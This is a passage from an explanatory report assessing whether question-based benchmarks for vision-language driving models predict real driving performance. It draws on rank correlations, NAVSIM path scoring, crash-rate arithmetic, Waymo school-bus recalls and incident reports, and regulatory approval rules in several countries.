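| Gemma 3 12B | 46.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| DA-DriveLM 4B | 38.3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A *rank correlation* measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* models without ties,

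ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two places. Qwen2.5-VL 72B came first on the questions and second in driving, so its *d* is 1. Gemma 3 12B came sixth and eleventh, so its *d* is 5. Over all 15 models, the overall question score and the driving score have a rank correlation of about 0.63.

The developers report correlations with driving for the three ranks: 0.664 for perception, 0.596 for context and 0.418 for reasoning. With 15 models, two unrelated orderings would produce a correlation above 0.52 or below −0.52 about one time in twenty, so only the perception and context correlations are distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level.

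These results don't show that perception predicts driving better than reasoning does. With only 15 models, the approximate 95% ranges overlap heavily, at 0.23 to 0.88 for perception and −0.12 to 0.77 for reasoning. The models are also less varied than their number implies, because ten come from three families (Qwen, InternVL and Gemma) and most of the others build on models from those families.

Perception's lead over context also depends on how the developers weighted the tasks. They gave more weight to tasks whose scores overlapped less with the others. When all tasks count equally, the correlation for the eight perception tasks falls to 0.55, slightly below the 0.59 for context. One heavily weighted perception task is to draw a box around an object in pixel coordinates. The two models built on Qwen2.5-VL scored 67 and 63 on it, and no other model scored above 6. The others may have scored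 low only because they used a different coordinate system.

Both tasks behind the reasoning rank have more basic problems. The ordering task gives points for each pair of images in the right order, so a random answer scores 50 on average. All 15 models scored between 44 and 50.3, so this task hardly measured anything. On the other task, predicting what a road user will do, ReasonDrive led by 16 points, but its developers had trained it on DriveLM, which supplied some of the questions. The low correlation may therefore reflect these two tasks more than it reflects reasoning.

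### A ranking of drivers that nearly all failed

The driving scores are very low. The best model averaged 12.6 out of 100, seven of the 15 scored below 1, and the best score for merging was 3.0. The score for each scenario is

score = route completed (%) × safety × efficiency

Hitting a pedestrian makes the safety term zero, and hitting another vehicle multiplies it by 0.2. A collision also ends the run. A model that drives efficiently along 15% of the route and then hits a car scores 15 × 0.2 = 3, the same as the best merging score.

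No model in the study drove anywhere near safely, so the correlations show which models failed less badly but not whether question scores would separate a safe driver from a slightly unsafe one. The size of the differences is also lost in ranking. Pixtral came twelfth with 0.704 and InternVL3.5 8B thirteenth with 0.702, and this gap counts as much as the 3.3 points between first and second place. Each model drove each scenario only once, and the developers advise caution about small differences.

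The form of the answer may have been part of the difficulty, since most of these are general-purpose models that nobody had trained to express driving as a steering value. A related problem arose in the real-car trial with the Toyota Corolla, where Ramabadran and colleagues found that the format of the tools' output and the description of the task together determined whether the models would drive or refuse.

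A training experiment is in some ways better evidence than the correlations, because the developers changed a model's training and observed the effect. They trained Qwen3-VL 8B on the types of question where it was furthest behind the best model, without any practice at driving. Its driving score rose from 0.9 to 8.0 and its yielding score from 0.7 to 16.7, so training on questions can evidently improve a model's driving.

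It is less clear what the questions taught the model. Training on perception questions alone raised the driving score to 4.9, context questions to 5.2, and prediction questions to 4.6. These gains are almost equal, although the correlations would suggest a smaller one for prediction. After training on prediction questions, the model drove better even though it scored worse on most perception tasks and all four context tasks. Perhaps any practice with short, exact answers about traffic helps a model give usable steering commands. Training on unrelated questions with the same kind of answer would test this, but the developers did not try it.

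### Planned paths predict better than questions, if the score is right

Other open-loop tests score a model's planned path. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues collected published results to see which of these scores predict closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive. Their study covers planned paths, not answers to questions, so it can't validate a question test, but it does show how much a score's ability to predict driving depends on what the test rewards.

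The older measure is path error, the average distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took. A perfect predictor would have a rank correlation of −1 with the driving score, because a smaller error should mean better driving. Wang and colleagues report −0.36 for seven planners, which could easily be due to chance. The correlation calculated from their printed values is about −0.14, so the relationship may be weaker than they report. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven, 0.73 m, but the second-lowest driving score.

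If the recorded driver passed a child in a school zone at 50 km/h, a planner that does the same has no path error, while one that slows to 30 km/h has a large one.

NAVSIM's score takes safety into account:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort + 5 · progress) / 12

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The first two multiply the rest, so a path that causes a crash scores zero however comfortable it is. Across eight planners, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score, which would rarely happen by chance even with so few planners.

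Progress along the route was the best single predictor, at 0.83, while avoiding collisions reached only 0.45. Collisions still matter, but all eight planners avoided them in 97.8% to 99.5% of NAVSIM's scenes, so their scores on this measure differed little. The best models' scores on a question test also differ little once they answer nearly everything correctly.

SafeDrive scored best on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but ranked only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, saying that Bench2Drive penalizes slowness. This explanation is partly doubtful, because the driving score in the protocol used for these eight results doesn't penalize slow driving. Running out of time or blocking the road could still have lowered the score.

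The eight planners also differ in size, sensors and training data, and newer ones tend to be better at everything. A high correlation across them therefore doesn't guarantee that raising one planner's NAVSIM score will improve its driving. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which open-loop errors and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve within one family of models, but not across families. A developer might learn more from comparing successive versions of its own model than from a public ranking.

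### From wrong answers to crashes

Even a perfect correlation between test scores and safe driving would only rank the models. It wouldn't show how often each one crashes. If a model makes the right decision 99.5% of the time, makes one decision per second, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of driving for 200 seconds (under three and a half minutes) without a mistake is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%.

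This sounds alarming, but most wrong decisions harm no one. In the merge, a model that moves over at once gets the policy question wrong, and the driver behind then brakes gently. Accuracy is only one of three factors in a crash rate:

crashes per mile = decisions per mile × share that are wrong × share of wrong decisions that end in a crash

At 30 mph (48 km/h) and one decision per second, a car makes 120 decisions per mile. If 99.5% of them are correct, 0.6 per mile are wrong. American driving results in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a figure discussed below. The car would match that rate if one in about 55 million of its wrong decisions caused a death. A question test doesn't measure how often wrong decisions cause deaths, which depends on speed, on what other road users do and on whether the car corrects itself a second later.

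Mistakes are also not independent. A model that misreads a school sign will probably keep misreading it all the way along the street. If 200 decisions consist of 20 scenes with ten identical decisions each, the chance of getting them all right rises to 90%, but each failure lasts for ten decisions. Ten wrong decisions in a row are much more dangerous to a child on the kerb than one that the car corrects after a second.

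A perfect score leaves a similar gap. If a model's true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

p ≈ 3/n

A model that answers 1,000 questions correctly could still have an error rate as high as 0.3%, which would be roughly one wrong decision every three miles at 120 decisions per mile. That limit applies only to questions drawn at random from the same source, so correct answers about American junctions put no limit on the error rate at Japanese ones.

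### How many miles would be enough

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same rule to miles on the road. Human drivers have a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A single death within that distance raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

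Driverless taxis are beginning to cover such distances. By July 2025, Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles, and by October it was adding about two million a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator that investigates vehicle defects. At that rate, 275 million miles would take 2.6 years and 8.8 billion about 85 years, though a larger fleet would take less time.

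Comparing a taxi fleet's death rate with the national rate for human drivers can mislead, because the national rate includes rural roads, old cars and drunk drivers. A fleet that keeps to city streets should have a lower rate even with ordinary human drivers. Developers also keep changing the software, so miles driven with last year's version are only indirect evidence about this year's, as Waymo's trouble with school buses shows.

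### Stopping for a school bus and staying stopped

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. A theory question about this rule would be easy. Official records give unusually detailed examples of Waymo's cars following the rule at first and then breaking it. These failures aren't evidence against question tests, because no authority approved the cars based on one.

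On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its other side, passing close to children getting off.

Waymo explained the cause of this kind of failure in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. While the car was waiting for a bus, the system could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. The feature already existed, but the behaviour appeared only after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do.

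The cars had the rule in some form, since they stopped or began to stop, but a second rule then overrode it. This resembles the conflicts in DriveCombo, where one rule requires what another forbids, except that here the conflict arose several seconds after the right decision. The correct answer to a question about the moment of arrival would have been "stop", which is what the cars did or began to do.

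Waymo's system had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, but that record didn't predict a fault introduced by an update in August. Waymo knew of 12 citations for passing stopped school buses between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. A rate per mile is a poor measure here because it depends on how often the cars encounter stopped school buses. The share of stopped buses that the cars passed would be more useful, but the recall notice doesn't give it.

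The notice covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had new software by 17 November, and Waymo reported no collisions. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, records that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 passings and asked the company to stop driving while children travel to and from school.

A case from 12 January 2026 had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. The car then sent a human assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

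This was in effect a driving question with two options, and the wrong answer led directly to a violation, though nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. Human drivers often break this rule too, so a fair comparison would need the rate at which they do so on the same streets.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software update had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said every affected car had the new software. Waymo responded that it has had no citation involving a school bus since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

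Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they had entered closed motorway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled them to. Waymo had already recalled 3,871 vehicles in June because of closed motorway construction zones, a recall that NHTSA (2026) acknowledged in a letter to the company. As with the school buses, the vehicles had difficulty staying stopped for police. A test could cover this by repeating the same question every second until the officer waves the car on.

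### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that this happened during morning drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran across the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to Waymo. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) adds that the child was nine years old and was crossing between junctions in a school zone.

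Waymo said that the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h) before it hit the child. TechSpot reported that Waymo also cited a model of human driving in which a fully attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car's quick reaction made a large difference. The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, so a collision at 14 mph would have had more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

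This comparison begins when the child appears and seems to put the human driver at the same speed as the car. A careful driver might have been going more slowly past a row of double-parked cars outside a school. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious given the time, the place and the children nearby. It is also looking at how the system should behave in school zones, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits.

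A correct answer to the invented school-zone item would not have shown whether a model could avoid this collision. Option B is to slow to 30 km/h, and the Waymo car was already below that speed. The relevant decision was how fast to drive before any child was in view, given what the parked vehicles might be hiding. A good question about this scene would show the street with no child visible and ask for a speed. Its answer key would be hard to write, because 27 km/h was apparently too fast to avoid a collision on this occasion but would have been harmless on most others.

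It is easier to check whether a car obeys the speed limit at all. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition about Tesla's driverless taxis, which the agency began to review in October 2026. The petitioner alleges that the cars exceed the speed limit in active school zones and supplied three links to video footage. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the allegation justifies a full investigation, and the file lists no crashes.

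Incidents like these are strong evidence that a particular failure is possible. They are weaker evidence of how common it is, because they come to light through school cameras, news reports and the company's own monitoring, which can miss failures. A question test is better for measuring how often a model answers wrongly, because its developers know exactly how many questions they asked.

### What regulators accept as evidence

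The rules for approving automated vehicles vary widely between countries, but none of the main regulatory systems accepts a score on driving questions as proof that a vehicle can drive.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents with tests of the vehicle on a test track and on public roads. On the track, the vehicle must handle situations such as a car cutting in, a stationary obstacle and a pedestrian crossing its lane. UN guidelines from 2022 for automated driving in general add simulation, as well as monitoring after the vehicle is in use. They organise the tests around a catalogue of traffic scenarios.

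The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, requires similar evidence. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that its simulator represents the real vehicle and its surroundings well enough. The regulation also suggests a target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 mph, this is one death per 300 million miles, less than a third of the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Proving that a vehicle meets this target by driving alone would take about 900 million miles without a death, which helps explain why regulators also rely on audits and simulation.

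In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Under the Act, these vehicles are meant to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is close to the standard for a human driving test, but it applies to how the vehicle drives. The Act leaves much of the detail about evidence to further regulations.

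The United States has no federal driving examination for automated vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection. Some states, including California, require companies to get permits before running driverless cars. NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall once a defect appears, so much of the federal scrutiny of a car's driving decisions comes after the car is on the road, as it did with the school buses.

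China began a national pilot scheme in November 2023. To take part, manufacturers submit a vehicle for simulation, track and road tests, and for checks on matters such as cybersecurity and software updates. Approved vehicles may drive only in designated areas.

A manufacturer could still include question tests in its safety documents, for instance to show that a model recognises the school signs of each country where it will be sold. An auditor would then have reason to ask for evidence that test results match behaviour on the road, as the EU already does for simulators. There is little such evidence at present. *DriveHierarchy*, which comes closest to providing it, warns that even strong results in its driving scenarios don't show that a model is ready for real roads, and that nobody should use the test as a certification standard.
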